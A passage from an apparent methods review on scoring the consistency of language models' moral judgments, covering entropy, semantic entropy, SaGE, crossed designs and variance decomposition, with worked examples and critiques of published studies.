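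The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71 and describes self-consistency as strongly predicting flip rates, but the body doesn't explain where these figures come from. One guess is that they come from an analysis without the split, which would tend to give higher values. The difference is substantial, since a correlation of 0.49 accounts for 24% of the variation in flip rates and one of 0.71 accounts for 50%. The lower range is the better one to cite because its method is documented. GPT-4.1's figure may be low partly because its verdicts seldom varied, and a predictor that is zero for most posts can't distinguish between those posts.

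Splitting the sample does not remove the flips that chance would produce without any edit. The fitted curves put the flip rate at 15% to 25% for a normalized entropy of 0.05, and at 35% to 55% for 0.4. If a post has two competing verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 66/34, and two runs of the unedited post would disagree 45% of the time, which is the middle of the 35% to 55% range. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would produce flips only about 3% of the time, far below the fitted 15% to 25%.

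The clearest evidence that edits change verdicts comes from dilemmas where the model gave the same verdict in nearly every sample before the edit. Edits may affect high-entropy dilemmas just as much, but verdicts on those already disagree nearly half the time across repeated samples, so an edit can't increase the disagreement much. High entropy is still a useful sign that a verdict may not hold up, but it is weaker evidence that the dilemma is especially sensitive to wording.

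### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the verdicts, not on which verdicts they are. Suppose one model divides its answers evenly between "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault", while another divides them evenly between "the other party is at fault" and "the narrator is at fault". Both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the first model always clears the narrator, while the second blames the narrator half the time. In the repeated runs of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 45% of the 78 changes in verdict altered whether the narrator was to blame, and entropy does not distinguish these changes from the rest.

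A model can score well on entropy or divergence, as on other consistency measures, and still give the wrong verdict. In some of MoralChoice's clear scenarios, at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action, such as faking a foul in a basketball game.

Averaging over dilemmas discards more information. An average entropy of 0.5 bits could mean that a model's verdicts vary moderately on every dilemma, or that they never vary on half of the dilemmas and split evenly on the rest. Sauter and Schirmer's boundary mass helps distinguish these cases. It is the share of scenarios in which the probability of breaking the rule lies within a chosen distance of 0.5. They use it to judge whether a high flip rate reflects real sensitivity to context or just many near-ties.

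Researchers can make entropy reflect the seriousness of a change by merging verdicts before calculating it. If "the other party" and "no one" both become "narrator cleared", the entropy of the model that always clears the narrator drops to 0, while the other model's stays at 1 bit. For more flexibility, researchers can assign a penalty to each pair of verdicts, as Krippendorff's alpha does, and report the average penalty between two random answers. With a penalty of 1 for a change in the narrator's blame and 0.25 for any other change, the two models score 0.125 and 0.5. Setting the penalties is a moral judgment, so researchers should publish them with the score.

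## Scoring answers written in free text

Comparing the wording of free-text answers is an unreliable way to score their consistency, because the same advice can be phrased in different ways and a small change in wording can reverse it. For example, "You should tell your friend, because the truth will help her" and "You should not tell your friend, because the truth will hurt her" give opposite advice, but a score that compares wording would rate them as consistent.

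One solution is to sort the answers into a fixed list of verdicts and then apply the scores used for verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did this by telling the models to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. It then coded each reply as one of two actions or as having no clear stance. This works if the researcher can list the possible answers in advance, but real advice often falls outside the list, such as "Give her partner a week to confess first". Semantic scores compare the meanings of the answers directly, so they don't need a list.

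### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find answers to factual questions that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one run to the next. They sampled ten answers to an identical prompt at a temperature of 1. They then used a second model to test for entailment, and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other. The test included the question as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as equivalent answers to a question about the French capital.

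The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

This is the same sum as in Scherrer and colleagues' action likelihood, except that the clusters come from the answers instead of a list of actions. A simpler version estimates each sum from the share of sampled answers in the cluster, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

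On factual questions, semantic entropy predicted a model's errors better than an entropy that treats every phrasing as a different answer. In random pairs of one question the model got right and one it got wrong, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the simpler entropy. Earlier, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) checked its clustering method, a two-way entailment test, against 300 hand-labeled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of factual questions and 95.5% accurate on another. These figures may not apply to moral advice, which is usually a paragraph long and contains several claims.

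Suppose the invented model had answered wording B in free text, with nine answers in favor of telling the friend and one against. If the clusters match the verdicts, the semantic entropy is 0.469 bits, the same as for the yes-or-no answers. To measure the effect of rewording, a researcher can cluster the answers to all five wordings together and, as before, split the total entropy into a part within wordings and a part between them.

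Short replies to different wordings can be clustered wrongly, because "yes" to "Should I tell my friend?" contradicts "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?" *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which forms clusters from embeddings instead of entailment, attaches the question to each answer before comparing them. When the question is paraphrased, this can make two identical answers look different, because the compared text includes the question's wording. Rewriting each reply as a full sentence, such as "The narrator should tell the friend", avoids both problems.

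### Verdicts and reasons

Whether two moral answers count as the same depends on whether the comparison includes their reasons. "Tell her, because she would want to know" and "Tell her, because she may need a medical test" recommend the same act, but neither entails the other. Two-way entailment therefore puts them in different clusters, so a model that always gives the same advice can have high semantic entropy if its reasons vary.

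The effect can be large. Suppose the nine answers in favor of telling the friend give three different reasons, three times each. Counting only verdicts, the entropy is still 0.469 bits. Counting verdicts and reasons together, it is 1.895 bits. The two figures are connected by a standard rule for entropies, where $V$ is the verdict and $R$ is the reason:

$$H(V, R) = H(V) + H(R \mid V)$$

The last term is the average entropy of the reasons among answers with the same verdict, here 1.426 bits. Reporting the two terms separately shows whether the verdicts vary or only the reasons given for them.

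Someone who just wants to know what to do will care mostly about the verdict, but a researcher who wants to predict how the model will judge the next case will care more about the reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons given by models and people. In one example, which involves a stolen car, somebody offers an excuse for neglecting a duty at a toll booth. People and models all rejected the excuse, but most people considered it irrelevant to the duty, while the models responded to the theft and called the case morally wrong. If the car had not been stolen, the people's reason would still apply, but the models' reason would not.

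Clusters can also be too fine for reasons unrelated to morality. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters as the launch date of a television service, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct descriptions of what happens to heated ice failed the entailment test because they presented the information in a different order.

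A researcher can reduce such errors by telling a judge model what to ignore. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, had GPT-5-mini group answers that expressed the same core clinical idea, whatever their wording or level of detail. The study calls the clustering of open answers "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid. For moral advice, a researcher could tell the judge to group answers that recommend the same act to the same person. Researchers should publish this instruction with their results because it determines which answers count as inconsistent.

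Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, compared entire arguments. They wrote four dilemmas. In one, a dying mother with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. For each dilemma, they wrote nine prompts, three emphasizing duties, three outcomes and three character, and gave them to three small open models. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the responses into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then looked for conflicts between pairs of responses.

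The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the duty-based prompts about the mother, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four dilemmas, nine of 36 pairs conflicted for the duty-based prompts and seven of 36 for the outcome-based ones.

These rates are not comparable to flip rates, because some of the conflicts are only between the reasons given. In a worked example, one response says that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two conditions are not identical. But both responses say that the lie can be seen as compassionate, and neither gives a firm verdict. The prompts are also not paraphrases, since one is about whether it is right to lie despite a duty to be truthful, and the other is about whether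 it is right to tell the truth despite a duty to protect the mother.

### Hedged answers

Many free-text answers don't give a clear verdict, and how a researcher handles them can determine the score. Suppose six of ten answers say "tell her" and four say "it depends". Treating "it depends" as a third verdict gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Splitting the four hedged answers evenly between "tell her" and "don't tell her" gives 0.722 bits. Leaving them out gives 0, the same score as if all ten answers had said "tell her".

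*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used judge models from two families, Claude Opus and GPT, to label free-text answers as for, against or noncommittal. It then averaged only the answers that took a side. This is a reasonable way to measure which way a model leans, but a consistency score calculated this way would reward a model for hedging whenever it was unsure. Judge models can also refuse to label an answer. The Opus judges refused to label 294 answers to two veterinary dilemmas, and the GPT judges labeled 291 of those as "for". Dropping every answer that either family refused to label would have removed these nearly unanimous verdicts.

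Requiring the model to take a clear stance avoids the problem but changes the behavior under study. A model that would normally answer "it depends" may pick a side almost at random when told to choose, which would make its advice to users look more contradictory than it is.

Some hedged answers amount to a verdict when read against the prompt. "Tell her if you are certain" means "tell her" under wording B, where the narrator says "I have found out". "It depends on how close you are" remains undecided because none of the wordings gives that information. Scorers can therefore check each condition against the facts in the prompt, record the corresponding verdict if those facts settle it, and otherwise count the answer as undecided. Refusals need their own category, as they do with fixed verdicts. For their longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than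 half of the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown". That makes sense for detecting missing knowledge, but not for measuring consistency.

### When sameness is not transitive

Clustering answers by meaning only makes sense if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if answer A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this to reduce the number of comparisons, checking each new answer against only the first member of each existing cluster.

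Strict logical equivalence is transitive, but an entailment model's judgments may not be. For example, a model might classify "You should tell her" as equivalent to both "You must tell her" and "It would be good to tell her", but not classify those two as equivalent to each other. The entropy of the three answers then depends on their order. If "You should tell her" comes first in the list, both of the others join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "You must tell her" comes first, "It would be good to tell her" ends up in its own cluster and the entropy is 0.918 bits.

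Looser definitions of sameness make this worse. For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "Honesty matters here" matches both "Honesty matters here, so tell her" and "Honesty matters here, but don't tell her", so the vague answer could bring two opposite verdicts into one cluster.

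The simplest safeguard is to shuffle the answers, repeat the clustering and report how much the entropy varies. Comparing every pair of answers is more thorough, and ten answers form only 45 pairs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several clustering methods with a person's groupings. Entailment and embedding methods both scored about 0.6 to 0.9 on its measures of agreement, and neither type was clearly better.

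Other scores avoid clusters by treating the answers as points in a graph and the relations between them as links. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys these methods, some of which preserve the direction of entailment. Kernel language entropy builds a matrix of graded similarities, scales it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes their entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that this generalizes semantic entropy. For example, if three answers share one meaning and two others share an unrelated one, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.971 bits, the same as for clusters of three and two.

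The approach in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) seems especially suitable for moral advice because it separates answers that are different from answers that are incompatible. "Tell her today" and "Tell her in writing" are different, but a person can follow both. Neither is compatible with "Keep quiet". One of the paper's scores is the share of answer pairs that are incompatible, which is two out of three in this example. An ordinary entropy score would treat all three answers as equally distinct.

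### Semantic graph entropy

Semantic graph entropy, or SaGE, is the best-known score designed for free-text moral answers. Bonagiri and colleagues define moral consistency as following equivalent rules of thumb in similar situations. A rule of thumb is a short moral principle inferred from a question and its answer, such as "You should be honest with your friends".

The tested model answers five paraphrases of each question. A language model then reads each question with its answer and writes a rule of thumb, with instructions to include a judgment and an action and to make the rule understandable out of context. The rules become the points of a graph, and the links between them are the distances between their embeddings. Researchers can also skip the rules and embed the answers directly.

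Rules of thumb remove much of the style and detail that make two answers look different or alike. However, they are another model's interpretation, and the tested model may not have used any such principle. The rule can also change when the question changes, even if the answer is "yes" both times. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that generating the rules may add some inconsistency.

### Checking the formula

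Two versions of the formula are in print. The preliminary paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, uses the cosine distance $d$, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Each vertex gets a probability proportional to its total distance from the others, and the mean distance $D$ scales the entropy of these probabilities. With the entropy divided by its maximum, $\log n$, as in the final paper, the score for $n$ answers is

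$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}, \qquad \text{SaGE} = 1 - D \cdot \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

The preliminary paper prints the formula without the division by $\log n$. With the paper's ten paraphrases and natural logarithms, that version could produce a negative score when the mean distance is above about 0.43.

The final paper replaces distance with similarity throughout and omits the minus sign from the entropy. Bonagiri's thesis repeats this version. For identical answers, every similarity is 1 and every vertex has a probability of $1/n$, so the printed formula gives a score of 2 instead of 1. It gives 2.25 for five answers if each answer's similarity to itself is included, as the printed sums imply. Restoring the minus sign doesn't help, because identical answers would then score 0 or less. The published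 scores all lie between 0 and 1 and tend to be higher when the answers are more alike, so they probably come from the distance version.

Even in the distance version, nearly all of the information about consistency is in the mean distance, and the entropy adds very little. The entropy measures how evenly the total distance is spread over the answers, not how many different meanings they have. If five answers are all equally far apart, the entropy is at its maximum whether the distances are tiny or huge.

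The table compares SaGE with the plain mean similarity and with semantic entropy for five answers, assuming that the semantic clusters match the verdicts.

| Verdicts of the five answers | Similarity within a verdict | Similarity across verdicts | Mean similarity | SaGE | Semantic entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.9 | – | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.660 | 0.685 | 0.722 |
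| 3 to 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.971 |
| 3 to 2, similar phrasing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.971 |
| All the same, varied phrasing | 0.5 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

SaGE is never more than 0.025 above the mean similarity in these examples. The gap is largest when one answer is far from all the others, because that answer then accounts for much of the total distance.

The last two rows show a more serious problem, which affects SaGE and every other score based on average similarity. Five answers that split 3 to 2 over whether to tell the friend score 0.84 if phrased alike, while five that agree score only 0.50 if phrased differently. How often this happens depends on the embedding model. Bonagiri and colleagues chose one trained on entailment data, which should help it separate contradictory statements, but they report no direct test of this.

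Since the entropy adds so little, the plain mean similarity is the better choice when a researcher wants a graded score. It is easier to explain, and *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* proposes it as a standalone measure. Semantic graph density, a baseline in *SeSE* (2025), is also a weighted average of pairwise similarities, with the sign reversed.

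### What the published scores show

The highest SaGE score among the 11 models was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. The table lists eight of the models.

| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| OPT-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.595 | 0.575 |
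| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |

The two GPT models score highest when the answers themselves are compared, but well below Falcon and the larger Llama model when the comparison uses rules of thumb generated from those answers. Perhaps the GPT answers shared a polished style that the rules removed, or perhaps the rule generator treated them less consistently. The GPT scores also come from only a tenth of the questions.

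The maximum SaGE score of 0.681 means roughly that the average distance between answers was 0.32, which could reflect a few contradictions or many small differences in phrasing. SaGE is not a success rate, so this score does not support the interpretation in Bonagiri's thesis that even the best models fail to reason consistently more than 30% of the time. In the preliminary paper, paraphrased questions selected for having the same meaning scored only 0.860, so a model that gave the same advice every time in different words might also score nearer 0.86 than 1.

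The two papers also differ on which GPT model is more consistent. The preliminary paper reports 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, and the final paper reports the reverse. The other scores for the two models' answers are also swapped, so one paper probably mislabels the rows. Until that is settled, these results can't support the final paper's claim that GPT-3.5 is more consistent than GPT-4.

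A similar problem affects an experiment on improving consistency. Bonagiri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep a human-written rule of thumb in mind while answering, and its SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. However, the main results list GPT-3.5's original SaGE score as 0.478, although its three other similarity scores are the same as in the experiment's baseline. The preliminary paper lists those same three scores under GPT-4, with a SaGE score of 0.533. Depending on which baseline is right, the improvement was 0.110, 0.070 or 0.015. Part of it may also come from repeated wording, since a model that receives the same rule each time is likely to reuse the rule's words.

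### Do people agree with SaGE?

To validate the score, Bonagiri and colleagues selected 500 items that called for a moral opinion. Annotators marked whether the answers in each pair were semantically equivalent, and they agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868. The researchers used these marks to calculate an entropy for each question, then correlated the entropies with the automatic scores.

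| Score | Correlation on answers | Correlation on rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.391 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE (shared words and sequences) | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| SaGE | 0.561 | 0.592 |

SaGE did best, but its correlation of 0.592 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the human measure. SaGE and BERTScore also use different embeddings, so SaGE's lead doesn't show that graph entropy helps. A fair test would compare SaGE with the mean similarity of the same embeddings, and the arithmetic above suggests the two would be almost tied.

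The benefit of rules of thumb is also uncertain. In the final paper, using them raised SaGE's correlation by 0.031, which is about the standard error of either correlation with 500 items. The gain was much larger in the preliminary paper, where the correlation on rules of thumb was 0.696. The preliminary paper describes a different validation, with 1,000 questions and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, but its four correlations on answers match the final paper's to three decimal places, so at least one of the descriptions may be wrong.

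The human measure also has a weakness. If the entropy is calculated from the shares of "equivalent" and "not equivalent" marks, it is zero both when annotators consider all the answers equivalent and when they consider none equivalent. The share of equivalent pairs would have been a clearer standard.

### Correcting for a model's style

A similarity score can also be high because a model writes the same way about everything. Kasat and colleagues describe a "fixed rhetorical register" that hardly changes from one dilemma to the next. If a model opens every answer by calling the matter complex and closes by recommending empathy, even its answers to unrelated questions will look alike.

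Comparing unrelated texts provides a baseline. Sauter and Schirmer did this when they checked their edited dilemmas. The average similarity between an edited scenario and its original was 0.90, while random pairs of scenarios averaged 0.27. The same idea works for answers, with pairs from different dilemmas as the baseline. If $S$ is the mean similarity of answers to one question and $S_0$ is the baseline, a corrected score analogous to kappa is

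$$\frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

If two models both have a mean similarity of 0.6 but have baselines of 0.2 and 0.5, their corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The correction removes the effect of a uniform style, but it doesn't help with contradictions that the embeddings miss.

### Short answers and long ones

A model's short answers may also reflect different values from its long ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on five families of small open models, each before and after training to follow instructions and match human preferences. Their main source was DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible actions, and each action is linked to a set of values. For example, telling people about a health problem might express honesty and courage, while keeping it secret might express privacy and independence.

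For the short answers, the models only chose an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used TrueSkill, a rating system from multiplayer games, to estimate the strength of each value. Each value's rating starts at 25, rises when the model picks an action linked to that value, and falls when the model picks the other action. One model's final ratings were 32.3 for respect and 20.3 for avoiding conflict.

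For the long answers, the models wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those they agreed with most. GPT-4o extracted the arguments and matched them to a list of 301 values. Values that appeared earlier on average counted as more important.

The two sets of value preferences were only weakly correlated, and training improved the match modestly. Preferences also varied among the long answers, with the 10- and 20-argument versions matching each other better than they matched the five-argument version. On 63 survey questions about topics such as crime and automation, the correlations between preferences in answers of different lengths were generally lower than on everyday dilemmas, and training did not reliably raise them.

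These results are a good reason not to assume that a multiple-choice test reveals which values a model will emphasize in an essay. They are weaker evidence that the model's views change. One measure is based on which action the model chooses and the other on the order of its arguments, so they could disagree even if its views were stable. GPT-4o was also instructed to ignore the text's stance and extract every argument, including those against the model's own position.

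Noise lowers the correlation further. In classical test theory, the observed correlation between two measures is the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, even identical preferences would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang compared ten samples of each long answer and found that consistency varied between models. They suggest that OLMo-7B's low consistency across samples may explain why its long answers matched its short answers poorly.

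Comparing verdicts would be a more direct test. The long prompt told the models to begin with arguments for the action they agreed with, so a researcher could check whether that action matches the model's short answer, running both prompts several times to allow for sampling noise.

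## Separating sampling, wording and option order

When two prompts differ in both wording and option order and the verdict changes, the cause could be the wording, the order or chance. A researcher can separate these causes with a crossed design, which combines every wording with every option order and runs each combination several times. The invented data set uses this design, with five wordings and two orders making ten prompts, each run five times.

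### Why one change at a time is not enough

A plan that needs fewer prompts is to start from one prompt and change a single feature at a time. Suppose a researcher starts with wording A and "yes" printed first, which got "yes" five times out of five. The answer is still always "yes" after swapping the option order or switching to wording B, C or E. Switching to wording D gives "yes" three times out of five, so it remains the usual verdict. The researcher would report a flip rate of zero, but wording D with "no" printed first never got a "yes". Starting from A, that flip takes both changes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

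A researcher who started from wording D would reach a different conclusion, because swapping the option order under that wording flips the usual verdict. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another, and measuring it requires data on combinations of those features.

Libert and colleagues mostly changed one kind of feature at a time in a simulated insider-trading scenario, with 300 runs per version. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. Rewording the messages gave a V above 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for renaming the software tools or the traded stock. This ranking applies only to changes made while everything else stayed at its original setting.

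Full crossing quickly multiplies the number of prompts. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, crosses four prompt components, including the item's wording and the symbols for the options, which produces 625 prompts for a single questionnaire item. But the design makes it possible to measure the effect of changing one component while the other three stay the same.

### Splitting the variance

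If a model answers "yes" with probability $p$, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of a single verdict is $p(1-p)$. The invented model answers "yes" 80% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.160. A crossed design splits this total into four parts. Let $p_{wo}$ be the share of "yes" under wording $w$ and order $o$, let $p_w$ and $p_o$ be the averages for each wording and each order, and let $\bar p$ be the overall average. With $W$ wordings and two orders,

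$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_o (p_o-\bar p)^2}_{\text{order}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2W}\sum_{w,o}(p_{wo}-p_w-p_o+\bar p)^2}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2W}\sum_{w,o}p_{wo}(1-p_{wo})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The shares of "yes" for the five wordings are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Their average is 0.8, so the first part is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01)/5, or 0.064. The shares for the two orders are 0.92 and 0.68. Each is 0.12 from the average, which gives 0.12², or 0.0144.

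| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0640 | 40% |
| Option order | 0.0144 | 9% |
| Interaction of wording and order | 0.0096 | 6% |
| Sampling | 0.0720 | 45% |
| Total | 0.1600 | 100% |

This follows the same logic as the entropy identity, but the variance between prompts also splits into wording, order and their interaction. The interaction arises because printing "no" first lowers the share of "yes" by 60 percentage points under wording D, by 20 under B, C and E, and not at all under A. D alone accounts for 78% of the wording variance.

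### Subtracting the sampling noise

The raw variance between wordings is too high an estimate of the effect of wording because it includes sampling noise. Even if the true share of "yes" were 80% under all five wordings, ten draws from each would rarely produce exactly eight "yes" answers for all five. The observed shares would differ, and those differences would be included in the estimated effect of wording.

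The correction starts with the sampling variance. Five verdicts from the same prompt vary slightly less around their own average than around the true probability, so the raw figure of 0.072 is multiplied by 5/4 to give 0.090. The average of ten draws therefore has a noise variance of 0.009. Four-fifths of that, or 0.0072, is included in the raw wording variance, because that variance is measured around the five wordings' own average. Similar calculations give the noise in the other parts.

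| Source | Raw variance | Expected noise | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0640 | 0.0072 | 0.0568 |
| Option order | 0.0144 | 0.0018 | 0.0126 |
| Interaction | 0.0096 | 0.0072 | 0.0024 |
| Sampling | 0.0720 | – | 0.0900 |

Most of the wording effect remains after the correction, but chance alone would be expected to produce three-quarters of the interaction. When D is left out, the raw variance among the other four wordings (A, B, C and E) is only 0.0019, less than the 0.0056 expected from noise. The corrected estimate is negative, which researchers usually report as zero. So the data give no sign that the model responds differently to those four wordings.

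The corrected figure of 0.0568 applies only to these five wordings. If they are a random sample from a larger population of wordings, the estimate for that population is higher, because a small sample tends to understate the spread. Dividing the sum of squares by 4 instead of 5 gives 0.080, and subtracting the noise of 0.009 leaves 0.071.

Libert and colleagues build the same kind of correction into a stability score. For one severity level, it is

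$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\max\big(0,\; s^2 - \bar p(1-\bar p)/n\big)}{v_{\max}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per paraphrase, and $s^2$ is the variance of the shares across paraphrases, calculated by dividing by the number of paraphrases minus one. The maximum of $s^2$, $v_{\max}$, is 0.30 for five paraphrases. When there are several severity levels, the fraction is averaged across them before the square root is taken. With option order ignored, the invented data score $1 - \sqrt{0.064/0.30}$, or 0.54.

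Their noise term is 0.016 here instead of 0.009, because they assume every paraphrase has the same true rate. This overstates the noise when the rates differ, but with their 100 runs per paraphrase the term never exceeds 0.0025. Without any correction, a model that says "yes" half the time under every paraphrase would seem less stable than one that always says "yes", although wording affects neither.

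### Generalizability theory and mixed models

Generalizability theory extends this approach to tests with many items. It distinguishes the object of measurement, which here is the dilemma, from the facets, which are conditions that could have been different, such as wording. A facet is random if its conditions represent a larger universe to which the researcher wants to generalize. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both its essay tasks and its raters as random. In a moral test, wording can be a random facet, but option order is better treated as fixed when there are only two options, because no other orders exist.

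Suppose each dilemma receives the same $n_w$ question templates, with $n_r$ runs of each, balanced over the two orders. The dependability coefficient is

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_{dw}^2}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_w n_r}}$$

The variance between dilemmas is $\sigma_d^2$, and the sampling variance is $\sigma_e^2$. A template that raises the share of "yes" for every dilemma adds to $\sigma_w^2$, and one that raises it for only some dilemmas adds to $\sigma_{dw}^2$. Leaving out $\sigma_w^2$ gives the relative coefficient, which concerns only how dilemmas compare with one another. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates both kinds of coefficient, with models and prompts as its facets. If each dilemma has its own paraphrases instead of shared templates, the data can't separate $\sigma_w^2$ from $\sigma_{dw}^2$.

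The variance components also help with planning. Suppose a researcher can afford 50 queries about the invented dilemma and wants to estimate the share of "yes" over all similar wordings. With the estimates of 0.071 for wording and 0.090 for sampling, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.071}{n_w} + \frac{0.090}{50}}$$

Sending one wording 50 times gives a standard error of 27 percentage points. Using five wordings with ten runs each lowers it to 13 points, and using 25 wordings with one run in each option order lowers it to 7. New wordings therefore reduce the error far more than extra runs of the same wording.

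*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies a crossed design to models that grade texts, combining each of 210 responses with three phrasings of the scoring instruction. When a model always gives the same score to an identical prompt, repeated scoring yields a reliability of 1.000, even if another phrasing would have changed the scores. The crossed design can still detect this effect of phrasing.

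A mixed-effects logistic model does a similar job but works with log-odds instead of probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{order} + u_w + v_d$$

The terms $u_w$ and $v_d$ are random shifts for the wording and the dilemma. The model assumes that they are independent and normally distributed, and that all effects add up on the log-odds scale. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a model of this kind to their human survey, with random shifts for participants and scenarios.

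Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. A drop of 2.5 in log-odds takes a share of 98% down to 80%, and a share of 60% down to 11%. If printing "no" first has that effect under every wording, five answers to D would all be "no" more than half the time. So the invented results for D fit a model with no interaction on the log-odds scale, even though the drop in percentage points is three times as large as under B.

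Analysts must also choose which random shifts to include. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares several versions of a statistical model for moral ratings from 1 to 7, one of which gives each repetition its own shift. That shift makes sense if runs with the same number share something, such as their date, but not if every run is a fresh conversation on the same day, because the run number is then arbitrary.

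Crossed data help little if the analysis pools the components. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how far they agreed with statements about utilitarian ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran each of the nine original statements ten times with each of six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale. Averaging over the versions cancels a model's bias toward one end of the scale. However, Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of 30 averages as inconsistent because the pooled variance was too high, and that variance includes differences between statements. A perfectly consistent model would have had the highest possible variance if it always strongly agreed with two of the four statements about harm and always strongly disagreed with the other two.

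### What a "yes" contains

Option order is only one thing that can influence a yes-or-no answer. When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it gives a particular word, the option at a particular position in the printed list and an affirmative verdict at once. Haonan Huang of Princeton University separates these three in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

The test consists of 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one action breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit, and the other follows the rule. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models took the test in 23 configurations that differ in their reasoning settings, for a total of 1.35 million trials, all at a temperature of 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary medicine.

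Huang first measured each model's stance by asking how acceptable each course of action was, without using any yes-or-no question. The 24 versions of this question combine two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), two scale directions, three wordings and the two courses of action. The stance is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the other, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, average ratings of 0.8 and 0.3 give a stance of +0.5.

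The stance on a dilemma varied between versions with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, sampling noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance between versions, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. The largest part of the form variance, 44.6%, came from switching between asking whether the act was acceptable, whether it was right, and whether one should do it. Those are arguably different moral questions, so some of this variation may be justified.

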